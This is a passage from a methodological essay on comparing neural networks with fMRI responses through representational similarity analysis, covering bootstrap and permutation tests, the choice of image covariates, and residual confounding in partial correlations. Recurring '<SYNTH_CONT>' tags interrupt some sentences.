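| Revised, main result | Separate for each person | Different runs only | Images | 0.053 | 0.039 to 0.069 |
| Revised, alternative | Average of three people | Different runs only | Images | 0.077 | 0.055 to 0.099 |

The intervals for the two headline results, in the top two rows, don't overlap, but the drop from 0.076 to 0.053 comes almost entirely from scoring each person separately. The alternative analysis in the bottom row uses the averaged matrix again and is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, although it still leaves out same-run pairs. Its score is practically unchanged (the 0.076 should have been rounded to 0.075), and its interval is five and a half times as wide.

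The first interval, published as ±0.004, is about what a textbook formula gives for independent observations. With N independent pairs and a correlation near zero, the interval extends 1.96 / √N to either side, which is 0.0039 for 258,840 pairs. By the same formula, an interval of ±0.022 corresponds to about 8,000 independent pairs.

Some conclusions still hold with the wider intervals. In V1, the untrained network still scored 0.031 higher than the trained one, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.043. Leutenegger computed that interval by scoring both networks on the same resampled images and taking the difference each time. This is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because an odd selection of images may raise or lower both scores together.

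Other conclusions no longer hold when images are the unit. In LOC, the first version gave the untrained network a score of −0.005, with an interval from −0.009 to −0.001, which suggested a small but real negative match. With images as the unit, the interval for the averaged matrix runs from −0.018 to 0.004. This includes zero, so there is no longer any reason to think the score differs from zero.

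### Relabelling images

A permutation test estimates how often a score this high would occur if the network had no relation to the brain region. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the image labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a score at least as high as the one from the real data.

In the six-pair example, we can check all 24 possible orders of the four images, including the original. Five of them give a match score of 0.657 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 5/24, or 0.21. Shuffling the six ranks freely, as if the pairs were independent, would give 720 orders and a p-value of 0.09. The free shuffle breaks up the three pairs that contain image A, so it rarely reproduces their agreement. Relabelling the images keeps those pairs together, and all six orders that leave A in place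 give a score of at least 0.54.

Leutenegger's first version shuffled the entries of the brain matrix freely when it tested differences between networks. With 258,840 entries, shuffling this way gives chance correlations a standard deviation of about 0.002. A match score of 0.004 would therefore be significant at the 5% level, which helps explain why nearly every comparison in V1 had p < 0.001.

A simple and common permutation test shuffles the network's labels and leaves the brain and pixel matrices aligned. This also destroys the network's relation to the pixels, a weakness that ecologists have studied in detail. Alternatives shuffle residuals instead of the original matrices.

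### New images or new people

A stimulus bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary if the same participants saw other images, so it can't show whether other people's brains would give the same result. Leutenegger notes that the intervals describe only the three participants in THINGS and the eight in NSD.

To generalise to new people, one treats each participant's score as an observation and runs a t-test or resamples participants. Schütt and colleagues recommend the t-test for fewer than about 20 participants, because resampling a small group underestimates the variance. With only three participants, these tests have little power. In one of Leutenegger's analyses, the untrained network led by 0.028, 0.056 and 0.008 in the three THINGS participants. A t-test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.16, even though the image-based interval for the lead is well above zero. A sign-flip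 test measures how often random signs would produce a mean this large. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/8 with three participants and 1/256 with the eight in NSD.

If a test accounts only for variation between people, a chance difference caused by the selection of images can look like a real difference between models. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 images, then gave the simulated participants a smaller random selection of them. With tests of this kind, the false-positive rate rose with the number of participants, and at 40 participants it was 60% instead of 5%. Adding participants makes the estimate of the models' performance on those particular images more precise, so a chance difference on them is more likely to appear significant.

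Most claims about networks and brains are meant to hold for other images and other people, so testing them requires resampling both. Simply resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 1, differences between images 4, and noise 2, so that the true variance is 7. Resampling people gives 1 + 2 = 3, because the estimate includes the noise. Resampling images gives 4 + 2 = 6 for the same reason. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by doubling the sum of the two single estimates and subtracting the joint one, which gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In their simulations, the corrected version kept false positives below 5% and was less conservative than the uncorrected one. It is available in rsatoolbox and is probably the right default when there are enough participants.

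### The partial Mantel test

Ecologists have used the partial correlation of distance matrices since the 1980s, calling it the partial Mantel test. They might use it to test whether populations at different elevations differ genetically by more than geographic distance predicts. The three matrices would then hold the genetic distances, elevation differences and geographic distances between populations, and the ecologists would compute the p-value by relabelling the sites.

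Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured how often Mantel tests give false positives. They simulated pairs of maps that were independent but spatially autocorrelated, meaning that nearby places had similar values, as with rainfall or elevation. They sampled both maps at 50 sites, tested for a relation, and repeated this 200 times for each setting. Without autocorrelation, the false positive rate was close to the intended 5%. With the strongest autocorrelation, it was 25% to 40%, and up to 55% with 200 sites. The rate was also high, at 27.5%, in a realistic case that used the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated variable with the spatial pattern of a parasitic infection.

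The relabelling causes this problem. Two independent smooth maps often resemble each other by chance, since each has only a few peaks and troughs. Relabelling the sites turns one map into unstructured noise, which rarely resembles the other map. The test therefore compares the observed correlation with a range that is much too narrow. The correlation itself was not biased, averaging only 0.005 over the simulations in the worst setting.

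Controlling for geographic distance, which was meant to prevent this, barely helped. A linear regression on distance captures little of the variation in a variable that rises and falls across a map, so the residuals remain autocorrelated. Guillot and Rousset tried four ways of permuting the data and got nearly the same error rates with each.

Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, are less severe. Over a wider range of settings, they found inflated error rates only when both variables were autocorrelated. With several covariates, false positives increased with the number of autocorrelated matrices in the regression. Distance matrices can also make a strong relation look weak. When two quantities correlated at 0.5 across 100 objects, the matrices of their differences correlated at only 0.17, and a correlation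 of −0.5 also gave +0.17. A brightness matrix is likewise built from differences in one value per image, so a low correlation with it doesn't mean that brightness has little to do with the responses.

Scanner drift affects only the brain data, and false matches require both variables to be autocorrelated. Drift alone therefore shouldn't produce false matches with a network unless similar images were shown close together. This fits the small effect that same-run pairs had on the networks' scores.

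Image properties are more worrying because both the network and the brain region may respond similarly to photographs that are alike in brightness, layout or the amount of blank background. The pixel matrix then measures closeness between photographs as geographic distance does between sites on a map, and a linear regression on it may leave much of the shared structure behind. Relabelling compares the result with a network whose responses are unrelated to the images. Almost any network that receives the images will do better than that, so a small p-value for the partial correlation is weak evidence of anything beyond some leftover association.

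The stimulus bootstrap is safer here because it keeps each image's pixels, voxel pattern and activations together, which preserves the structure that relabelling destroys. It still can't identify the source of the remaining association. Ecologists can also model the dependence between sites because they know where the sites are, but photographs have no agreed coordinates that would allow this.

The bootstrap also assumes that the images are independent draws from a larger collection. THINGS-720 comes reasonably close to this because it has one photograph per object. When a set has ten photographs of each object, or multiple frames from the same film, the images are not independent, and the researcher should resample whole objects or films instead.

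## Choosing which image properties to control for

The partial correlation works with any covariate matrix, so the researcher must choose which image properties to control for. Leutenegger tried several on the same kind of network and the same brain data, THINGS-720. The untrained network's lead over the trained one grew, shrank or hardly changed, depending on the property.

### A result that passed the pixel control

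In April 2026, Leutenegger asked whether a network's learning rule, the procedure that adjusts its weights, affects how well it matches the brain. Backpropagation sends an error signal backwards through the network using the same weights that carried activity forwards, which real neurons probably can't do. Leutenegger compared it with three rules meant to be more biologically plausible. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. Predictive coding adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between a layer's activity and a prediction of that activity. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which of its two units fires first.

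Leutenegger trained four copies of the same small network, one with each rule, and left a fifth untrained. The training set was 8,000 pictures from ten classes, each 32 pixels wide. The network trained by backpropagation classified 75% of new pictures correctly, and the untrained one classified 10% correctly, which is chance.

The table gives the V1 scores from the first version of the study, before and after the pixel control.

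| Network | Match score | After removing pixel similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| STDP | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| Predictive coding | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| Backpropagation | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Every score fell by less than 0.01 and the ranking stayed the same. Leutenegger concluded that the effect was "genuine representational structure beyond low-level image statistics". But the untrained network lost about 5% of its score, backpropagation about a quarter, and feedback alignment more than half.

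The scores in the revised version are lower, but the pattern is the same. Controlling for pixel similarity lowers the untrained network's score from 0.053 to 0.051 and the backpropagation-trained network's from 0.022 to 0.017, so the untrained network's lead grows from 0.031 to 0.034.

Leutenegger later found a bug that had left the predictive coding and STDP networks in training mode while they processed the photographs, so their activations depended on which other photographs were in the same batch. With participants scored separately, fixing the bug cut predictive coding's V1 score from 0.039 to 0.012 and STDP's from 0.045 to 0.027. Controlling for pixel similarity had lowered both networks' scores only slightly, so the bug accounted for much of the score that remained after the control.

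Even without the bug, the conclusion about "low-level image statistics" was much broader than a control for pixel similarity could support. These statistics include brightness, contrast, colour and edges, and the pixel matrix measures none of them directly.

### What each covariate measures

The table shows how much three other pictures differ from the earlier row of four grey pixels, with values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, on five measures. Brightness is the difference in mean value, and contrast is the difference in standard deviation. For the histogram column, I sort the pixel values into eight equal bins and take the correlation distance between the counts. For edge energy, I add up the squared steps between neighbouring pixels in each picture and take the difference.

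| Picture | Pixels (correlation distance) | Brightness | Contrast | Histogram | Edge energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter, with half the contrast (0.45, 0.45, 0.85, 0.85) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Stripes (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Mirror image (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brighter picture is closer to the original than the mirror image is in the pixel matrix, but farther from it when the images are compared by brightness, contrast or histogram. Of the four measures that ignore position, only edge energy distinguishes the stripes from the mirror image.

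For real photographs, mean luminance is a weighted average of the red, green and blue values over all pixels. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, used two common sets of weights for different analyses. The choice hardly matters, since the two resulting sets of luminance values correlated at 0.997 over the 720 photographs. Each image has one value, so the luminance matrix holds the absolute difference between the values of each pair of images.

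Contrast is the standard deviation of luminance. Computing it over the whole image gives a single number, which is high for a black kettle on a white background and low for a foggy field. Computing it in small windows gives a map of where the image has detail. The map is closer to what a V1 voxel can respond to, because each voxel covers only a small part of the visual field.

A colour histogram counts the pixels in each of a set of colour ranges. In the August 2026 follow-up, Leutenegger divided each of the three colour channels into eight ranges, which gives 512 bins. The histogram records that a photograph is mostly white with some brown, but not where the brown is.

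Mean colour reduces an image to three numbers, its average red, green and blue. The follow-up compared these by correlation distance, which ignores overall brightness. For example, an image with averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a distance of 0 from one with averages of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, although the second is far brighter. The matrix therefore measures differences in something like hue, and the distance is undefined for a perfectly grey image.

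Gabor filters are small striped patches that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. They have long been used as a simple model of V1 neurons, and Gabor energy measures how strongly they respond. GIST, a popular summary of scenes, uses similar filters but averages their responses within each cell of a coarse grid, often 4 × 4. GIST can therefore show that a picture has a horizontal edge across the middle and fine texture at the bottom, which global edge energy cannot.

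### Controlling for brightness

In the follow-up, Leutenegger correlated five covariate matrices with the V1 matrices.

| Covariate | Correlation with V1 |
|---|---|
| Mean luminance | 0.054 |
| Colour histogram | 0.031 |
| Mean colour | 0.020 |
| Pixels | 0.020 |
| Gabor energy (depending on image size) | 0.012 to 0.027 |

The April study controlled for pixel similarity, which was one of the weakest predictors of V1 on the list. This was an easy test to pass, because controlling for a covariate that is nearly unrelated to the brain data can't reduce the match between the network and the brain by much.

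Whether to control for luminance was harder to decide. Removing it halved the untrained network's score, from 0.053 to 0.026, and cut its lead over the network trained with backpropagation from 0.030 to 0.017. The trained network's score must therefore have dropped from 0.023 to about 0.009, so luminance accounted for a larger share of its score than of the untrained network's.

Gabor energy did surprisingly badly for a model of V1. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argued that a voxel pattern preserves the location of contrast better than the orientation of edges, which may be one reason. There is also no sign that resembling Gabor filters helps a network match V1. Leutenegger also tested ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on ordinary photographs. The matrix from its early layers correlated with the Gabor matrix at 0.22 to 0.31, about ten times as strongly as the untrained network's did.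 Yet its correlation with V1 was 0.023 for full-size images, lower than the untrained network's.

In November, Leutenegger added controls for contrast and for a coarse luminance picture, a blurred 28 × 28 pixel greyscale version of the photograph. The next table lists the untrained network's lead in V1 after each control. The pixel row comes from the revised April study, where the lead started at +0.031.

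| Removed from both matrices | Lead over backpropagation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.030 |
| Pixels | +0.034 |
| Luminance | +0.017 |
| Luminance, mean colour, colour histogram and pixels | +0.024 |
| Luminance and contrast | +0.016 |
| Coarse luminance picture | +0.027 |
| Luminance, contrast and coarse luminance picture | +0.018 |

The formula for the partial correlation explains why some controls shrink a lead and others widen it. If we ignore the denominators, which are close to 1 for weak correlations, removing a covariate z lowers the lead by about

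r(z, V1) × [r(z, untrained) − r(z, backpropagation)].

When z is positively related to V1, controlling for it shrinks the lead only if z resembles the leading network more than the trailing one. Mean colour resembled the trailing network more, correlating at 0.24 with the untrained network's matrix and at 0.54 with the backpropagation network's. The formula gives a reduction of 0.020 × (0.24 − 0.54) = −0.006, so controlling for mean colour alone would have raised the lead to about +0.036.

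Leutenegger writes that "which reference one uses decides the verdict." Controlling only for pixels or mean colour suggests that the untrained network's lead was, if anything, understated, but controlling for luminance removes nearly half of it.

Controlling for more covariates doesn't necessarily remove more of the lead. The four-covariate control left a lead of 0.024, more than controlling for luminance alone did. But it also pushed the scores of all the trained networks well below zero, a sign that it was removing too much. When Leutenegger reduced the photographs to 32 pixels, the size of the training pictures, the two networks were level before this control and backpropagation led by 0.013 after it.

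In the table, contrast over the whole image seems to add almost nothing to luminance. Local contrast did much better in a separate analysis, in which Leutenegger fitted a mapping from image features to V1 voxels. Maps of luminance and local contrast, averaged over a 4 × 4 grid, give 32 numbers per photograph. Predictions from these typically correlated with the measured responses at 0.106, compared with 0.086 for predictions from the backpropagation network's 512 numbers. Pixel and Gabor features reached at most 0.021 with any grid. In NSD, the luminance and contrast maps also did best, at 0.417, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network.

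Maps of brightness and contrast are probably the strongest simple alternative to the networks in V1, and none of the covariates in the table fully captures them. It is unclear how much of the networks' success these maps explain. Combining them with the backpropagation network's features gave 0.090, worse than the maps alone. But the fitting method applied the same penalty to both sets of features, so Leutenegger draws no conclusion about how much they overlap.

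Before running the control, Leutenegger decided that luminance and contrast would count as an explanation if controlling for them reduced the lead to +0.010 or less. Neither this control nor the version that added the coarse picture, which removed 41% of the lead, met that threshold. Leutenegger eventually traced the lead to the normalisation of the voxel responses, which no image covariate measures.

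### A good covariate for one data set may be a poor one for another

Brightness matters much more in some data sets than in others. Leutenegger divided each covariate's correlation with V1 by the lower noise bound to account for differences in data quality.

| Image set | Luminance, relative to the bound | Coarse luminance picture, relative to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS-720 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
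| THINGS test photographs | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| NSD | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Luminance predicts V1 responses in THINGS-720 about as well as other people's brain responses do (a ratio of 1.04), but it is a minor factor in NSD. The pictures may explain part of this difference, because NSD shows whole scenes and THINGS shows single objects, some of them on plain backgrounds. But the ratio is only a quarter as high for the THINGS test photographs, which also show single objects. Normalisation probably contributes too, since the THINGS-720 ratio fell to 0.63 when Leutenegger subtracted each run's average response from the data.

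Which covariate works better also depends on the image set. The single luminance value does better than the coarse picture in THINGS-720 but worse in the other two sets. A researcher who chose luminance for NSD because it worked well in THINGS-720 would be using the weaker covariate.

The effect of controlling for luminance and contrast also varies by brain region. In LOC, the backpropagation network led the untrained one by 0.011, and removing luminance and contrast changed this to 0.013, whereas the same covariates removed nearly half of a lead in V1. This suggests that luminance and contrast don't explain the lead in LOC. But LOC responds to objects, so properties such as shape or texture would be better to control for there.

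### What other fMRI studies control for

Many fMRI studies use representational similarity analysis to test a hypothesis about the brain directly, with a matrix computed from some property of the images instead of one computed from a network. Their covariates tend to be more specific, because a specific hypothesis makes it clearer which alternative explanations to control for.

Wu and Li (2026), in *Three-dimensional scene boundary representations for wall orientation and distance are represented distinctly*, asked how visual cortex represents the walls of a room. They took 2,120 indoor photographs from NSD and estimated the orientation of the side walls and their relative distance from the viewer. Rooms that differ in these respects also differ in simpler visual ways, so they added three control models. GIST captured edges and their layout, a texture model captured surfaces, and object2vec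 captured meaning, based on which objects tend to occur together.

A single partial Spearman analysis included all the matrices, so each model's score excluded whatever the other models could predict. The relative-distance model still matched activity in V1 and neighbouring areas, while the wall-orientation model matched activity in regions further forward that respond to scenes.

Wu and Li did two things worth copying. They checked that the control models matched the regions they were supposed to describe, with GIST fitting early regions and the semantic model fitting later ones. If GIST had not matched early visual cortex, controlling for it would have shown little. They also published the ordinary correlations for the wall models next to the partial ones, so readers can see what the control changed.

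They then repeated the test on 30 people with photographs of rooms whose exact geometry was known. They considered whether V1 could also be driven by contrast in the centre of the picture or by clutter, since a deeper room has space for more objects. The wall effects remained significant after they controlled for both.

I am less sure that the V1 result concerns distance. Their measure of relative distance comes from how much of the picture each wall takes up, which is a property of the flat image. A bare wall that fills the left half of a photograph also leaves little contrast there, and V1 would respond to that. Controlling for central contrast doesn't address the edges of the picture, and GIST covers them only coarsely. When Wu and Li used the true distance in metres instead, it matched none of the regions they tested. They suggest themselves that the brain may rely on cues from the image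 rather than on exact distances. (They didn't control for overall brightness, but that probably matters little, given how weakly it relates to V1 in NSD.)

In *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2024) used 4,450 NSD photographs, each showing one person, to study which brain regions represent the person's pose. They controlled for low-level features with the C1 stage of HMAX, a model of early vision that pools the responses of edge filters over nearby positions and sizes. They also controlled for the body's size, its distance from the point where participants were looking, and its direction from that point. Earlier work had suggested that regions responsive to bodies are sensitive to size and position, so effects of either could be mistaken for effects of pose.

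Most of the pose effects remained, including some in V1. Zhu and colleagues also controlled for features from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline the objects in a picture, and again found similar regions.

They chose not to remove two other matrices, one computed from the photographs' captions and one from the angles of the joints. Both probably contain information about pose. You can infer a lot about where a man's arms are from a caption such as "a man swinging a tennis racket", so removing caption similarity would remove part of what the study was trying to find. Wu and Li did remove a semantic model, which also seems right, because you can infer little about the angle of a room's walls from knowing that it is a kitchen. Whether a covariate is a rival explanation or part of the hypothesis depends on the study.

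If a covariate is too similar to the model being tested, controlling for it leaves little variance to test. Zhu and colleagues also looked for regions that represent depth, by removing the two-dimensional pose matrix from the three-dimensional one. The two matrices correlated at 0.97, so only about 6% of the variance was left (1 − 0.97²). No region passed the group test, although seven of the eight participants individually showed some sensitivity to depth in the expected area. Because so little variance was left, the group result is weak evidence that no region represents depth.

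When each control model was compared with the brain on its own, HMAX C1 matched early visual cortex, as expected, but also areas much further forward, including some that respond to scenes. Low-level covariates are therefore worth including even when the claim is about a high-level region.

### How to choose

It is best to list rival explanations before computing any scores. A rival explanation is any image property that varies across the images and that both the network and the brain region could respond to. For a comparison with V1 using images of single objects, the list might include brightness, local contrast, the size and position of the object, and the amount of blank background. If the claim is that a network's layer matches IT because the layer represents categories, texture and outline shape belong on the list too.

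Some rival explanations involve factors other than the image itself. Leutenegger found that controlling for each photograph's position in the presentation sequence left the lead at +0.031, and that controlling for the brightness of the preceding photograph made no visible difference. Wu and Li checked eye movements in a companion experiment that recorded magnetic fields from the brain, and found that these movements did not explain the effects.

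The next step is to find a covariate for each rival explanation and correlate its dissimilarity matrix with those of the brain region, each network, and the other covariates. The correlation with the brain region needs to be judged against the noise ceiling rather than 1.

If a covariate meant to capture a plausible rival explanation is almost unrelated to the brain data, the explanation may still be right and the covariate a bad measure of it. The pixel matrix and the coarse luminance picture both describe the layout of a photograph, but the pixel matrix correlates with V1 at 0.020, while the ratio of 0.87 implies a correlation of about 0.044 for the coarse picture. The coarse picture is blurred and has no colour, and it is compared using Euclidean distance, which also reflects overall brightness. Anyone who tested only the pixel matrix would have underestimated how much the look of the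 photographs matters.

A covariate's correlations with the networks show in advance which way controlling for it is likely to move the comparison. If it correlates equally with both networks, controlling for it will lower both scores and leave the difference between them about the same, even if the covariate predicts the brain data well. Correlations between covariates show which ones have effects that the regression can separate. Two brightness measures that correlate at 0.997 are effectively one covariate, and including both only makes the regression less stable.

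Finally, the researcher should report the original score, the score after each separate control, and the score after all controls together, for every network and for the differences between networks. Five covariates can be combined in 31 ways, and if a paper reports only one, readers don't know the results of the other 30. Fixing the main control and a threshold in advance, as Leutenegger did with +0.010, removes most of the freedom to choose among them. In April, separate results for pixels and luminance would have shown a lead of +0.034 after one control and about half that after the other, making it hard to claim that the effect went beyond low-level image statistics.

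## Why a confound can survive the control, and why the control can remove too much

Controlling for pixel similarity can leave a match that comes entirely from a simple image property, and it can remove a match that reflects what the network and the brain region really share. Both errors follow from the formula for the partial correlation.

### A covariate that only partly measures the confound

Suppose a network and a brain region match only because both respond to the amount of blank background in a photograph. If the dissimilarity matrix for blank background correlates at 0.5 with both the network's matrix and the brain region's, then their match score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Controlling for blank background would reduce it to (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.

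But nobody has measured blank background. The researcher controls for pixel similarity, which correlates at 0.5 with blank background and has no other relation to the network or the brain region. The pixel matrix therefore correlates at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each of them, and the partial correlation is

(0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.1875 / 0.9375 = 0.20.

The control removes only a fifth of a match that is entirely due to the background. The table shows how other covariates would do.

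| Correlation of the covariate with blank background | Score after the control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even a covariate that correlates at 0.9 with the property it stands for, which most researchers would be pleased with, leaves a score of 0.06 after the control. That is more than the untrained network's entire score in V1.

Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability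 of 0.4, typical of a single questionnaire item, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. A spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

More data make this problem worse. With 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 9% instead of the intended 5%. With 30,000 observations it was 25%, even though the underlying correlations were half as strong. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. In the background example, adding images would narrow it around a partial correlation of 0.20, and a stimulus bootstrap would not reveal the error.

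The analogy isn't perfect, because heat ratings are noisy, whereas the pixel matrix measures pixel similarity exactly but is a poor measure of blank background. Asking more people would improve the heat ratings, but computing the pixel matrix again gives the same matrix. Using several different covariates can help if each is imperfectly related to the background in its own way. Two covariates that each correlate at 0.5 with blank background, and with each other only through it, would lower the score to 0.17, and ten would lower it to 0.07.

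Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying property from several measures and give less certain estimates when those measures are unreliable. This approach takes a lot of data. In their simulations, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power took about 80 observations when the covariate was measured perfectly and about 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. When only one measure exists, they suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and finding the reliability at which the conclusion changes.

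Something similar is possible here. If r_xy is the match score and r_xz and r_yz are the covariate's correlations with the network and the brain region, a single hidden property could account for the whole match if the covariate correlates with that property at

√(r_xz r_yz / r_xy).

This formula assumes that the covariate is related to the two matrices only through the hidden property. In the background example, it gives the correct value, √(0.0625 / 0.25) = 0.5. For the untrained network in V1, the small drop after the pixel control implies that the network's matrix correlates with the pixel matrix at about 0.15, so the formula gives √(0.15 × 0.020 / 0.053), or about 0.24. The whole match could therefore come from one property that correlates with the pixel matrix at only 0.24. That property would have to correlate at about 0.6 with the network's matrix and 0.08 with V1's, which is plausible,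 since brightness alone reaches 0.054 with V1.

### The lowest score that the control could have given

A match between a network and a brain region is almost certain to survive some controls. A researcher can identify these controls before running them, using only the match score, a, and the correlation between the covariate and the brain region, b.

On its own, the network explains a share a² of the variance in the brain region's ranks, and the covariate explains b². If p is the partial correlation, the network also explains a share p² of whatever the covariate leaves over. Together they explain b² + (1 − b²)p². Two predictors can't explain less than one of them does alone, so

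b² + (1 − b²)p² ≥ a².

When a and b are both positive and a is the larger, the partial correlation is also positive, and rearranging gives

p ≥ √[(a² − b²) / (1 − b²)].

This floor holds no matter how closely the network resembles the covariate. In V1, a is 0.053 for the untrained network and b is 0.020 for pixels, so the floor is about 0.049. The pixel control could therefore have lowered the score by at most 0.004, and the actual drop was 0.0025.

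The table applies the same calculation to all five networks in the revised version of Leutenegger's April study.

| Network | Match score in V1 | Lowest possible after pixel control | Actual score after pixel control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| STDP | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | about 0.01 | 0.017 |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | no floor | 0.007 |
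| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | no floor | 0.004 |

The control barely tested the strongest network, which the main claim depended on, although it was a serious test for the weakest networks.

Controlling for brightness, by contrast, could have reduced the untrained network's partial correlation with V1 to zero, because brightness has a slightly higher correlation with V1 (0.054) than the network does. That would have required the network's matrix to be almost a copy of the brightness matrix, with a correlation of 0.98 between them. The partial correlation actually fell to 0.026, which implies that the two matrices correlate at about 0.6.

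All these floors are approximate. The inequality holds exactly for a single network matrix and a single brain matrix, but the scores are averages over three participants and five copies of each network. Also, the 0.020 comes from Leutenegger's later study of image resolution, whose pixel matrix differs slightly from the one in the April study. For backpropagation, a and b are so close that rounding alone shifts the floor by a few thousandths.

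With several covariates, b becomes the multiple correlation, the correlation between the brain region's ranks and their best prediction from all the covariates together. Adding covariates can lower the floor but not raise it. If the floor stays close to the match score, the researcher needs better covariates, because passing the control adds almost no information beyond b.

### Relations that the regression misses

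A confound can survive even when the covariate measures exactly the right property, because the regression removes only what is linear in the ranks. Suppose a network and a brain region both treat the 10% of image pairs with the most similar pixels as alike and all other pairs as equally different. Pixel similarity then completely determines both matrices, and their match score is 1. But each matrix has only two values, so it is far from linear in the pixel ranks and correlates with them at only 0.52. The partial correlation is therefore (1 − 0.52²) / (1 − 0.52²), which is still 1.

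Real matrices are less extreme. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used this kind of regression to compare networks with each other. They made two random versions of ResNet-18, a network trained on ordinary photographs, by adding heavy noise to its weights, different for each version. On a similarity measure related to RSA, the first layers of the two random networks scored 0.99. The original network and a version retrained on a smaller image set scored only 0.95, although they should have had more in common. Removing the similarity of the input images lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

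The control therefore ranked the pairs correctly, but 0.43 is high for two networks that share hardly any learned features. Part of the score may come from their shared architecture, which processes the same images in similar ways, and part from input similarity that the regression missed.

Cui and colleagues checked for a curved relation by adding higher powers of input similarity to the regression. These hardly improved the fit in ResNet-18, especially in the early layers. That is reassuring for scores around 0.5, but less so for fMRI scores, which are often below 0.05. If a curved relation to pixel similarity explained an extra 5% of the variance in the network's ranks and an extra 0.5% in the brain region's, it could add √(0.05 × 0.005), or 0.016, to the match score. The backpropagation network's whole score in V1 was 0.022. Adding squared and cubed pixel ranks as covariates takes almost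 no extra work, so it seems worth doing routinely.

The covariate can also have the wrong form. A matrix of differences, such as the luminance matrix, assumes that two images with equal values evoke similar responses. This can fail for contrast. Two high-contrast photographs may evoke similar responses because both strongly evoke a pattern common to all images, whereas the responses to two faint photographs are mostly unrelated noise and so differ even when the photographs have equal contrast.

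With two strong images and two faint ones, the six pairs look like this.

| Pair | Response dissimilarity | Difference in contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | low | none |
| One strong, one faint (four pairs) | medium | large |
| Both faint | high | none |

The correlation between the two columns is zero, so controlling for the difference in contrast would change nothing, even though contrast determines every response dissimilarity in the table. A covariate based on the sum of the two contrasts would remove the whole effect. Leutenegger found the same problem with response amplitude, which measures how strongly an image's response pattern expresses the average pattern of all images. In one analysis of NSD, the untrained network led by 0.116. Controlling for differences in amplitude reduced the lead to 0.048, and controlling for sums reduced it to −0.009.

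### Removing what the two systems share

The control can also remove too much, because any match between a network and a brain region arises only through the images. A network's activations are a fixed function of the pixels, so covariates that captured everything in the images would predict the network's matrix perfectly and leave nothing to correlate with the brain. A match "beyond image properties" can therefore only mean a match beyond the properties that researchers chose to control for.

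V1 contains a map of the visual field, so a good model of V1 should preserve where things are in the picture. Suppose a network does this, and layout correlates at 0.5 with both the network and fMRI matrices and explains all of their 0.25 correlation with each other. If the pixel matrix measured layout perfectly, controlling for it would reduce the score to zero. The control would then have removed what makes the network a good model, but the three correlations are the same as in the blank-background example, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

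The same goes for category. If a network and IT both separate animals from tools, their match of 0.25 may be entirely genuine. But if most of the animals stand on grass and most of the tools lie on white, pixel similarity might correlate at 0.9 with category. The partial correlation would then be only 0.06, as in the table for blank background. In the four-picture example, where pixels and category correlated perfectly, the formula gives 0/0, so the partial correlation is undefined.

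Natural photographs contain many such overlaps. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, scanned four people looking at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They tried to predict the responses of three scene-selective regions separately from the amount of coarse and fine detail at four orientations, from raters' judgements of how far away the main objects were, and from the objects' categories. They fitted a mapping to each voxel instead of using RSA.

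All three descriptions predicted the responses, but they explained mostly the same variance. A street scene, for example, tends to have buildings, upright edges and distant objects. Controlling only for fine and coarse detail might have led the researchers to conclude that these regions hardly represent categories, and controlling only for categories might have led them to conclude that the regions hardly represent detail. Lescroart and colleagues conclude that there is no good basis for preferring any of the three, which seems right for these photographs.

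The brain can also use a simple property to arrive at a complex one. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a study of magnetic fields from the brain, removed a contrast matrix as a check. But it treats spatial frequency, the fineness of the detail in a picture, as helping category representations emerge. Regressing out spatial frequency to isolate "true" category representation would therefore remove part of what produces it.

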